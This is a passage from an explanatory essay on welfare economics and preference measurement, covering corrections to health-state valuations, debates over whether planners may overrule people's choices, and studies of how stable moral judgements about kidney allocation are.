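### Letting respondents remove their own answers

The EuroQol Group, a network of health researchers, has built a different method into its surveys. Its questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, describes health by five features: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, which makes 3,125 possible states. Each respondent values ten states by time trade-off, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

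Early surveys produced many inconsistent answers. *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module on the Improvement of Time Trade-Off Data* lists possible causes, including the order of the tasks, mistakes when people sort states into better or worse than dead, and interviewers who were still learning. EuroQol then added a feedback step. After the ten valuations, the respondent sees the states ranked in the order her answers imply. She can flag any state that seems misplaced but can't give it a new value, and the researchers exclude the flagged answers.

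Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module to Model EQ-5D-5L Health States*, measured the effect of this step in Hong Kong, where 1,014 people completed the survey. They counted an answer as inconsistent if it ranked a health state above one that dominated it.

| | With all answers | Without the flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one inconsistency | 287 (28%) | 195 (19%) |
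| Valuations available for the model | 9,990 | 9,475 |
| Weight for slight mobility problems only | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| Weight for the worst possible state | −0.803 | −0.864 |

About a third of respondents flagged at least one answer. Wong and colleagues write that 84% of them removed their inconsistencies, but this figure includes 193 people who had none to start with. Of the 147 who flagged an answer and had at least one inconsistency, 92 (63%) removed them all. Part of this improvement is automatic, because deleting either of two conflicting answers ends the conflict, regardless of which was wrong.

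The 193 people had passed the consistency check, yet they disagreed with some of the ranking when they saw it. The check covers only pairs in which one state is clearly worse, so it can't detect that someone has put severe anxiety above severe pain when she meant the opposite. A respondent can notice such a mistake herself, even though a rule for deleting inconsistent people would miss it.

But 140 people with inconsistent answers flagged nothing. They may have overlooked the conflict, wanted to finish, or stood by their answers. Those who did flag answers were younger and more often had higher education (24%, compared with 17% of the others), so the flagging step may reduce inconsistency more in some groups than in others.

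Removing the flagged answers changed the weights only slightly. The value of a cure would change by at most about 3%, with ten years in full health rather than the worst state worth about 18.6 QALYs instead of 18.0. The step lets respondents decide which answers to withdraw, and it added about two minutes for those who used it. Its main weakness is that researchers learn which answers people reject but not what they would say instead.

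### Correcting answers for attitudes to risk

A respondent can answer every question carefully, approve the resulting ranking and still give answers that mislead the researcher. If a woman says that the operation needs an 80% chance of success, she may find chronic pain fairly mild, or she may be very afraid of dying on the operating table. Under expected utility theory, her answer has only one interpretation. Full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, so the utility U of living in chronic pain is

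U = 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80.

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) object to using expected utility theory both to interpret people's answers and to recommend treatments. The theory may be a good guide to which treatment to recommend, but it is a poor description of how people answer questions about risk. They therefore interpret the answers with prospect theory, then use the resulting utilities to make recommendations with expected utility theory.

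The correction assumes that the woman compares the operation with staying in chronic pain. If it succeeds, she gains 1 − U. If it fails, she loses U. Let w⁺ and w⁻ be the weights she gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and let λ be the extra weight she gives to losses. She finds the operation and the pain equally good when

w⁺(0.80) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(0.20) × U.

Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(0.80) / [w⁺(0.80) + λ × w⁻(0.20)].

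If she took probabilities at face value and gave losses no extra weight, this would be 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20), which is 0.80 again. With Tversky and Kahneman's values from 1992, λ is 2.25 and w⁺(0.80) is 0.607, the same weight as for the 80% chance of €400. The weight for the 20% chance of a loss is

w⁻(0.20) = 0.20^0.69 / (0.20^0.69 + 0.80^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.3294 / 1.2816 = 0.257.

The corrected utility is therefore 0.607 / (0.607 + 2.25 × 0.257) = 0.607 / 1.185, or about 0.51. Loss aversion makes the larger difference. Correcting only for probability weighting would give 0.70, and only for loss aversion, 0.64.

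A similar correction works for the time trade-off. Someone who accepts eight healthy years in place of ten in a wheelchair gains better health for eight years and loses two years of life. Let U be the value of a year in a wheelchair, with a healthy year worth 1. If the loss counts 2.25 times as much as the gain, then 8 × (1 − U) = 2.25 × 2 × U, and U is 0.64 instead of 0.80. If she also cares less about distant years than near ones, she gives up the last two years more easily, and correcting for that raises U again.

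Unlike deletion, this correction changes how the researcher interprets everyone's answers, including those of people who never contradicted themselves. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker propose it for cases where the interviewer can't work through the biases with the person.

### Do the corrected weights agree better?

Researchers have mostly tested the correction by measuring the same preference in two ways. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker compared questions that ask for a probability, like the standard gamble, with questions that fix the probability and ask for a sure outcome as good as the gamble. The correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

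*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) reports a later experiment in which 65 economics students in Murcia answered questions about two health states. The students attended five sessions at least a week apart and used a different method in each. Prospect theory fitted their answers better than expected utility theory when one option was certain, as in the standard gamble, but not when both options were gambles.

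This suggests that an interviewer could avoid the problem by changing the question. She could offer a 35% chance of living in chronic pain, with death otherwise, and ask what chance of full health, also with death otherwise, would be equally good. If the answer is 28%, the utility of living in chronic pain is 0.28/0.35 = 0.80, and she may not need to correct it. One experiment with 65 students isn't enough to settle this, and a choice between two gambles that would each probably end in death may be even harder to imagine than the usual question.

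In 2019, Lipman and colleagues tested whether the correction could reconcile the standard gamble with the time trade-off. They measured how each of 99 students in Rotterdam weighted probabilities, losses and future years, and used those measurements to correct that student's answers. The two methods had given significantly different weights for all three health states, but none of the differences was significant after the correction.

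Agreement between two methods is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that either is right. In the experiments with the unpleasant noise, people's prices agreed because they all followed from the same arbitrary number. Two corrected methods could also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Lipman and colleagues call for further validation of the weights.

Another test is to ask the respondents. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public about six health states. The correction generally lowered the weights, and respondents also tended to lower them when they could reflect and adjust them directly. This supports the direction of the correction more strongly than its size.

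### One correction for everybody

Correcting a weight from 0.80 to 0.51 assumes that the woman has the attitudes to risk that Tversky and Kahneman published. If she takes probabilities at face value and isn't loss averse, her original answer was accurate and the correction makes it wrong. Lipman and colleagues measured each student separately in 2019 because people differ greatly in how they treat probabilities and losses. In the Dutch interviews, some people gave future years less weight and others gave them more.

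Errors for individuals can affect even a health service that needs only an average, because they don't simply cancel out. Suppose everyone says 80% and weights probabilities as above, but half have a λ of 1 and half a λ of 3.5, so the average λ is 2.25. Their utilities are 0.70 and 0.40, which average 0.55, whereas using the average λ for everyone gives 0.51.

Measuring everyone's attitudes avoids this problem but takes time. The Dutch interviews lasted about an hour each, even after Lipman and colleagues had cut the number of health states from ten to six to avoid tiring people. The extra questions can also produce inconsistent answers.

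Even a researcher who had measured the woman's attitudes perfectly would still need to know what she compares the operation with. The usual correction assumes that she compares it with staying in pain. She might instead judge every outcome by how much better it is than death, or how much worse than full health. Each comparison leads to a different formula, and so to a different cost per QALY for the €60,000 treatment.

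| How the researcher reads "80%" | Weight for chronic pain | QALYs from ten healthy years | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.80 | 2.0 | €30,000 |
| She compares everything with full health | 0.74 | 2.6 | about €23,000 |
| She compares everything with death | 0.61 | 3.9 | about €15,000 |
| She compares the operation with staying in pain | 0.51 | 4.9 | about €12,000 |

A health service that pays up to €20,000 per QALY would refuse the treatment under the first two readings and fund it under the other two. Before choosing a reading, its analysts can check whether the choice affects the decision. If the treatment cost €20,000 in total, the service would fund it under all four.

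## May a public planner overrule the choices people make?

Nadia went to her interviewer for help and could refuse any correction he suggested, but most people affected by a pension rule never asked for advice. Suppose a firm hires Marta. If it enrols new staff in its pension scheme automatically and lets them leave, she stays in. If she has to sign a form to join, she never gets round to it. The managers have to pick one of these arrangements, and they can't simply follow her preference, because she acts on a different preference under each arrangement even though her two options are the same.

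### What people would choose at their best

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their choices from their *true preferences*, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind to choose. Some philosophers call these *laundered* preferences. On this view, when people's choices differ from their true preferences, a planner should serve the true preferences.

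Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a similar test in their book *Nudge* (2008). They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They recommend *nudges*, which change how a planner presents options without removing any. They say the aim is to make people better off as judged by themselves. Automatic enrolment in a pension is an example. If Marta fails to join only because she keeps putting off the form, enrolling her gives her what she would otherwise have chosen, and she can still leave.

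Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, compare a planner who corrects people's mistakes with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child is right that chocolate is pleasant, so the parent is overruling him, not correcting a mistake. Correcting mistakes seems much less intrusive, so it matters a great deal whether people's choices are mistakes.

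Some choices are clearly mistaken. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. But most inconsistent choices can't be checked against an independent ranking like price. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others were given the mug first and then said at what price they would sell it back. Their median was $7.12. Every student could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational, but nothing in the experiment shows which price is mistaken.

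### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues argue that the proposal treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell's faults are poor information, miscalculation and failure to carry out decisions, and the planner tries to work out what the agent inside wants. None of the economists they criticise believes that such an agent literally exists. But the proposal works only if, without these faults, people would have preferences that don't depend on context, and Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence for that.

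They give the example of a cafeteria where Joe takes cream cake if it is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, the memory of a supercomputer and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, and the cafeteria's director can't learn from him what Joe "really" prefers.

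If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to rank cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. But an imaginary person's arbitrary ranking isn't a preference hidden in Joe. A person also doesn't need a complete ranking to avoid a money pump, since someone who refuses every exchange never loses money.

Another defence is that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, and that the reflective system is the rational agent. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective system probably evolved later, to help the automatic one with difficult problems. It may be good at checking a calculation and still lack a full set of preferences of its own.

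The argument applies to pensions too. With unlimited intelligence, Marta would know what each contribution is likely to be worth when she is seventy, but she might still not know how many holidays in her thirties to give up for a more comfortable old age. The objection is weaker against enrolment itself if she intends to join and merely forgets, because she has already weighed the alternatives.

### Joe's regret

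The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose term "preference purification" the critics adopted, responded in the same journal with *On the Econ within* (Hausman 2016). He questions whether the critics have shown anything wrong with purified preferences beyond two familiar worries: that they are hard to discover, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying preferences on their behalf.

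Hausman also thinks one can sometimes identify Joe's preference without imagining a second agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is evidence that he values health and appearance more than sweets. Where the evidence is less clear, he suggests experiments that present the options without bias.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply to Hausman in *'On the Econ within'* that nobody knows what an unbiased presentation would be. For example, choosing between two bets and pricing them both seem fair, yet preference reversals show that the two methods can rank the same bets differently. Joe may also value small pleasures and think that people shouldn't always keep their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought only enough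 money for fruit. Asking him which situation shows his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on where he is.

This reply works only if Joe's judgement changes with the setting. A planner can check this by asking him in front of the mirror, in the queue and an hour after lunch. If he wishes each time that he had taken the fruit, Hausman has good evidence for a preference, and the critics' account doesn't fit him. If his answers vary, calling one of them his real preference adds nothing to the record of what he said. The same check would separate workers who always wish they had joined the pension from those who wish it only after reading about poverty in old age.

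### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer planners a way to proceed without hidden preferences. The planner relies on choices alone and says nothing where they conflict. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In symbols,

x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

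Here C(X, d) is what the person would choose from the set of options X under the *ancillary condition* d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options on a form, that may affect her choice but that the planner considers irrelevant to her welfare.

Suppose Marta has joined the pension scheme and must choose a plan. One plan takes 5% of her pay and another takes 10%. A third, the costly plan, also takes 5% but charges much higher fees. The form comes with a leaflet about either household bills or old age, and neither leaflet contains anything she didn't already know.

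| Plans on the form | Her choice with the leaflet about bills | Her choice with the leaflet about old age |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% and costly | 5% | 5% |
| 10% and costly | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 5% | 10% |

She never chooses the costly plan when either of the others is available, so both rank above it. She sometimes chooses 5% over 10% and sometimes 10% over 5%, so neither ranks above the other. The managers can remove the costly plan, or at least avoid making it the default, without going against any choice she would make. They can't tell from her choices which of the other two to favour.

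Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation never produces a cycle, however erratic the choices are. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. A person offered all three couldn't choose y, because x is available, or z, because y is available, or x, because z is available. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for longer cycles.

The proof relies on knowing what a person would choose from the whole set, as Nadia's three job offers show. When offered two jobs at a time, she takes the bank over the hospital, the hospital over the university, and the university over the bank. Suppose she takes the bank when all three are on offer. The hospital then ranks below the bank, and the university below the hospital. The university and the bank are unranked, because she takes the university when only those two are on offer but the bank when all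 three are. The bank is therefore the only job with nothing ranked above it. An interviewer who asked only about pairs would find no best job, but could identify one by also asking which of the three she would take.

### Why so little may be ranked

A single reversal leaves two options unranked, even if the person chooses one of them in 99 situations out of 100. The more situations the planner considers, the more reversals she is likely to find. If one student's value for the mug moved between $3.12 and $7.12, as the groups' values did, the planner could say that the student is better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $8 than with the mug, but she could not rank the mug against $5. The prices influenced by arbitrary numbers in the unpleasant noise experiments would leave similar gaps.

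Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation that never overrules a choice ranks more pairs than theirs, so a planner who wants to rank more pairs has to overrule some choices. They also show that as people's choices become more consistent, the relation leaves fewer pairs unranked and approaches the usual ranking for a consistent person. The method is therefore most informative about people whose choices are already nearly consistent, although a planner has the least need of it for them.

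Some of the gaps are reasonable. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but who buys nothing when faced with thirty. Buying nothing may be best for him, since he chose it, but strawberry may also be best, since he chose it over each other flavour when the decision was easier.

Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't settle such conflicts. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who chooses one option a day ahead and the other when the moment comes. If the planner asks her in advance which choice to respect, she is as far from the reward as when she made the first choice, so her answer can't show that people judge better from a distance. Similarly, when a worker says in January that she wants to save more from July, her statement is one more choice, which she may contradict in July.

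### When can a planner set a choice aside?

Bernheim and Rangel allow a planner to discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain, some of whom are hurt or killed because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Someone who pulls a visitor back stops him from stepping out, but this is consistent with the choice he makes whenever he notices the traffic.

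They call a choice a mistake if it was made in a suspect situation and contradicts the person's choices in other situations. Suppose a short quiz shows that Marta overlooks her employer's matching contribution whenever she gets the leaflet about bills, but not when she gets the other one. The managers could then discard the first column of her choices. In the second column, she chooses the 10% plan over both others and the 5% plan over the costly one, so the managers can now rank all three.

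Discarding choices can add rankings but never removes one, so a planner who already favours the 10% plan has a motive to look for faults only in the leaflet about bills. She should therefore apply the same quiz to both leaflets. Bernheim and Rangel recommend checking how much the conclusions change when the suspect choices are included again.

In extreme cases, such as severe dementia, nearly all of someone's choices may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel suggest a planner could instead use the choices of similar people who understand their options. This approach is openly paternalistic, and it assumes the planner can tell who is similar in the ways that matter.

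### Three tests for a mistake

Confusion can be hard to detect, and people can also choose badly without being confused. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of finding bad choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people. It calls a choice *improvable* if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and calculated perfectly would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. Someone who uses a rule of thumb to save an hour of thought may be acting sensibly, even though the planner could do slightly better.

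Bernheim and colleagues distinguish three things that can go wrong. A person may misunderstand her options or their consequences, she may fail to pick the option that best serves her aims, or she may have the wrong aims. The researchers doubt that anyone can prove with evidence that a person's aims are wrong. For example, a critic might claim that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to health. The critic can show that these people don't know the risks, or forget them when thirsty. But if someone knows every consequence and still thinks the drinks are worth it, repeating facts she already accepts won't show that she is wrong.

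In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices. Some were between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $16 or an even chance of $30. In others, the chances of winning were a fifth as large, so the same person might also choose between a 20% chance of $16 and a 10% chance of $30. The sure sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payout in half of the tasks that offered one and a dollar less in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take it half the time. Among people who described the options before choosing, 74% of choices were for the sure sum. The safer option was 15 percentage points less popular when the chances were a fifth as large, which violates independence.

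The first test checks whether people understood the options. They filled in a table of the chances and prizes for each option, and the researchers treated a choice as suspect if the table was wrong. About 11% of the tables for the gambles contained an error. But caution and violations of independence were both more common when the tables were right.

| | Table correct | Table incorrect |
|---|---|---|
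| Choices of the sure sum | 75% | 67% |
| Drop in safe choices when chances are a fifth as large | 15 points | 8 points |

By this test, misunderstanding does not explain either pattern, but the test misses many bad choices. Bernheim and colleagues also gave people tasks in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a calculation such as 0.5 × $30. These tasks have a right answer, and people often got it wrong even after describing the options correctly.

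The second test records how confident people say they are in each choice and treats low confidence as a warning. The third checks whether the same pattern of choices appears in the tasks with a right answer and, if so, treats it as a mistake in both places. The third test classed caution and the violations of independence as improvable, while the second classed their absence as improvable.

Both tests had serious flaws. People often reported low confidence because they thought they might be unlucky, or because they liked the two options about equally. The patterns matched largely because some people mistook the riskless tasks for gambles. When Bernheim and colleagues made the absence of risk more obvious, or looked only at people who understood the tasks, caution and violations of independence remained strong for the gambles but became much weaker for the riskless tasks.

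They think wrongly accusing someone of a mistake is worse here than missing one, because a planner can add more tests but may use any accusation to overrule someone. By that standard, an inconsistency or a low confidence rating is not enough to justify intervening. A worker who is unsure about her pension plan may be worried about the stock market and not want anyone to change the plan.

### Does a planner need a theory of how people choose?

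If people's choices conflict and no test reliably finds the bad ones, a planner might try to explain how the conflict arose. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, compare welfare judgements made with and without a model of how people choose, and argue for using a model. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, likewise assume that a person has underlying preferences, which some cognitive process distorts differently in different circumstances. A planner who knows how the process works can infer the preferences from the distorted choices.

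A model can rank options that Bernheim and Rangel's relation leaves unranked. Suppose a worker picks the 5% plan over the 10% plan 80% of the time with the leaflet about bills, and 40% of the time with the leaflet about old age. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, her score for the 5% plan minus her score for the 10% plan is 1.39 with the first leaflet and −0.41 with the second. If the leaflets shift this difference by equal amounts in opposite directions, then without a leaflet it is the midpoint, 0.49. She would then pick the 5% plan about 62% of the time, so the planner ranks it first.

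But another planner might assume that only the leaflet about bills distorts her choice, by frightening her, while the other leaflet reminds her of something she cares about. He would rely on the second figure and rank the 10% plan first. The two planners have the same data but disagree about what distorts her choice. Observing more of her choices with these two leaflets won't settle that, although evidence about what she notices or forgets might.

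Infante and colleagues make a similar objection to the method that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used to correct health surveys for attitudes to risk. The method treats uneven weighting of probabilities as an error. But someone who makes Allais's choices has just read that the chance of winning nothing is 1%, and would say so if asked, so she doesn't have a false belief about that chance, even though she chooses as if she did.

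Infante and colleagues would still let a doctor use such a correction when he has to decide for an unconscious patient and has only her inconsistent survey answers to go on. They call this *regularisation*, and compare it to assigning one address to a person with two homes because an economist's model allows only one. The doctor may need consistent numbers too, but he shouldn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

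Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, contrasts two standards that a planner could apply without a complete model. The planner can respect only choices that stay the same across contexts, or only choices that people make after reasoning about them. The second standard can settle cases that the first leaves open, but the planner has to find out why people chose as they did. She can do that in a long interview, but it is much harder with a payroll file.

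### Widening people's options

Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, thinks planners should stop trying to identify preferences. Under his *opportunity criterion*, a policy benefits people if it gives them more options without taking any away, whether or not their preferences are consistent. In a review of Sugden's book, titled *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Collins describes this as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which requires that people could agree to a policy from their own points of view.

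Sugden also changes who the advice is for. Economists usually address a benevolent planner who wants to know what would be good for people, but he prefers to think of officials as agents working for citizens. Joe may know that the position of the cake affects his choice and still want the cafeteria to sell him whatever he feels like eating. On this view, an inconsistency in people's choices is no reason for officials to interfere, because nobody appointed them to correct it.

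The main difficulty for Sugden's criterion is that some people want fewer options. Marta may want a pension that she can't touch until she is sixty, because she expects to spend the money if she can withdraw it sooner. The criterion would count a rule that let every saver withdraw early as an improvement, because it would give her an extra option, even if she would pay to be without it. Sugden could reply that the Marta who wants the money at forty is the same person and has as much right to decide. But then he is taking one side in her disagreement with herself, just as a planner who locks the money away does.

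The criterion also doesn't help the firm make its original decision. Marta can join or stay out under either arrangement, so automatic enrolment neither adds nor removes an option. The managers could widen her choice by offering a locked plan beside an ordinary one, but they would still have to decide what happens to people who never return the form.

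## Which answer counts when a moral judgement changes between sittings?

Choosing a pension plan mostly affects the person who chooses, but whoever decides which of two patients gets a kidney transplant is deciding for other people, and the patient who loses out may die waiting. Some researchers hope to build programs that help with such decisions and reflect people's moral views. They show people pairs of imaginary patients, ask who should get the kidney, and fit a model to the answers. They usually ask each person only once, which makes sense only if that person would answer much the same way on another day.

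### Ten sittings in two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether moral judgements change between sittings by repeating questions. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Many people dropped out, so the results describe the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

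The researchers meant three of the six pairs in each study to be easy and three to be controversial. This pair divided people most evenly, with 53% of answers favouring patient A:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

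For the easy pairs, people gave their own more common answer about 99% of the time. For the four pairs that divided people, they did so 86% to 90% of the time, so 10% to 14% of answers departed from a person's usual one, though the paper's summary gives a range of 10% to 18%. Answers would differ between two sittings more often than this, because someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will disagree with herself at two randomly chosen sittings about 24% of the time.

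People also varied widely around these averages. For the pair above, 15 people always chose the same patient, while eight gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin at all 20 showings would give their usual answer about 59% of the time, so those eight were not far from chance.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and for the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. For this pair, those took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for their usual ones.

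The difficulty of the choice explains more of the changes. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used the weights to score each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the more often people changed their answers. This result is partly circular, because a person's changed answers on the repeated pairs also affect her estimated weights. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided the problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that were not repeated. They found the same pattern among 404 people who completed three to five sessions and who changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

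Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict choices between all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction 80% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. The 80% figure may understate how consistent people are, because one session provides too little data to determine a model. When the researchers simulated someone who applied a fixed rule perfectly, her models matched only 89% of the time. More than half of the mismatch between a real person's models could therefore arise even if her judgements never changed.

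### How people reach an answer

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about such cases, including a version of the pair above. Twelve chose A. One interviewee chose B for the extra years of life, another chose A because A had a dependant, and a third thought the other details cancelled out and decided by the waiting list.

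Some interviewees added up points for each patient. Others started with the consideration they cared about most and looked at the next only if the patients were close. Half used thresholds or something similar. For example, one treated two patients with dependants as equal on that count, because a parent's death would cause enormous suffering whether it left behind one child or two.

That interviewee's answers will look erratic under a model that gives every dependant the same weight. Thresholds can even produce a cycle of preferences when the person answering makes no mistake. This can happen if someone gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer when the difference is more than two years, and otherwise to whoever would gain more life.

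| Patient | Years waited | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 20 |
| Y | 5 | 17 |
| Z | 7 | 14 |

Suppose a respondent chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but Z over X. Before correcting this cycle, a designer should find out whether the respondent would give up the rule that produced it.

Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a detail mattered while they were explaining their views. One had said working hours shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their judgements. Some wanted more information, and a person who guesses a missing fact differently each time may give different answers for that reason alone. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of this inconsistency comes from people who haven't yet formed a stable preference, which fits the constructive view. They recommend adding short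 discussions to surveys so that researchers can see how a judgement develops.

### Six answers to four

If Ruth sees the pair above once in each of ten sessions and chooses A six times and B four times, a designer could use her answers in several ways.

| What the designer does | View | Who gets the kidney in 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her majority answer | Corrective | A every time |
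| Fits a noisy model and picks the patient with the higher score | Corrective | The same patient every time, probably A |
| Fits a noisy model and draws at random, using its probabilities | Descriptive | A about 60 times, B about 40 |
| Lets her say she can't decide, then tosses a coin | Descriptive | Each about 50 times, if she always says so |
| Predicts what she would say if informed and impartial | Corrective | Depends on the prediction |

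Following the majority means treating Ruth's four choices of B as errors, but the evidence for that is weak. Ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as six to four about three times in four. Even if Ruth has a 60% chance of choosing A at each sitting, another ten sittings would produce a majority for B 17% of the time and a tie 20%.

The order of her answers could matter more than the count. If she chose A in the first six sessions and B in the last four, she has probably changed her mind, and the majority answer is out of date. Only two of the 210 possible orders switch just once, so such a pattern would rarely occur by chance.

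A noisy model that used only Ruth's answers about this pair would put A's score 0.41 above B's, using the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice it would also use her answers about other patients, and could put B ahead if those answers gave a lot of weight to years of life. Such models work worst for people whose answers vary most. In the larger survey, Keswani and colleagues trained one type of model on each person's own answers, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Errors for the least stable group also tended to increase with time after training.

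### Allowing people not to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They showed 15 pairs of patients to 62 people who could answer "flip a coin" and to 60 who had to pick a patient.

| Group | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the other patient | Flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
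| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When people had to choose a patient, the more popular one got 83% of the choices. In the group that could flip a coin instead, that patient's share is 89% if the researcher ignores the flips and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Neither figure matches the 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced, so they leaned towards that patient but preferred not to choose.

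A forced choice can be stable and still misrepresent someone. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly favoured the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Repeating the forced question wouldn't reveal that preference, and a program trained on the forced answers would always choose the patient who drank less.

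People may want a coin flip because the patients seem about equal, because both have strong claims, or because each is better in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues turned such explanations into formulas. In the simplest one, the chance of a coin flip is

P(flip) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d),

where d is the difference between the patients' scores and λ measures how readily the person declines to choose. If λ is 1, she flips a coin 58% of the time when the scores are equal and 27% of the time when they differ by 2.

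In a second experiment, 106 people used the coin at least once. This formula fitted 29 of them best. A formula in which people decline to choose when both patients have strong claims fitted 22 best, and a neural network that provides no explanation fitted another 30 best. The researchers fitted each person's model to only 20 answers, so the individual results are uncertain, but no single explanation covers everyone. A designer who offers Ruth the coin should also ask why she takes it. She may think the patients have equal claims, or she may have no ranking of them.

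Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that language models rarely chose an option to express indecision, however the researchers worded it. A program built on a language model could therefore sound more certain than the people it is supposed to represent.

### What would Ruth say if she were informed and impartial?

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose predicting the judgement people would reach if they were not ignorant, forgetful, inattentive, confused, overly emotional or biased. They argue that this doesn't impose outside standards, because people themselves regard these influences as distortions. If Ruth chose B only on evenings when she was too tired to notice A's dependant, she would probably welcome the correction.

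But Ruth may have noticed everything at every sitting and still wavered. Like SuperReasoner choosing between cake and fruit, an ideally informed Ruth may have no settled way to weigh ten years of life against a dependant and a longer wait. Predicting a single answer would then attribute to her a judgement that even her ideal self doesn't hold.

People also disagree about what counts as a distortion. Some interviewees worried about their own biases, such as a parent's tendency to favour patients with dependants, and hoped a computer would be more objective. Others feared a decision without empathy. The designer would have to ask Ruth which of her feelings she wants removed. He could also test his prediction by giving her the missing facts and a quiet hour, then checking whether she reaches the same answer.

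### When reasons and choices conflict

Suppose Ruth says that years of life matter most, but usually chooses A, who would gain fewer. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that prioritise the stated reason in such conflicts. The methods rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating. If a person's values guided her choice, they should therefore appear in her explanation of it.

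Liscio and colleagues used a program to estimate each participant's values from their answers to a survey on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. The program's estimates came closer to those of human evaluators when it dealt explicitly with conflicts between participants' choices and their explanations. This result can't show that the explanations were truer than the choices.

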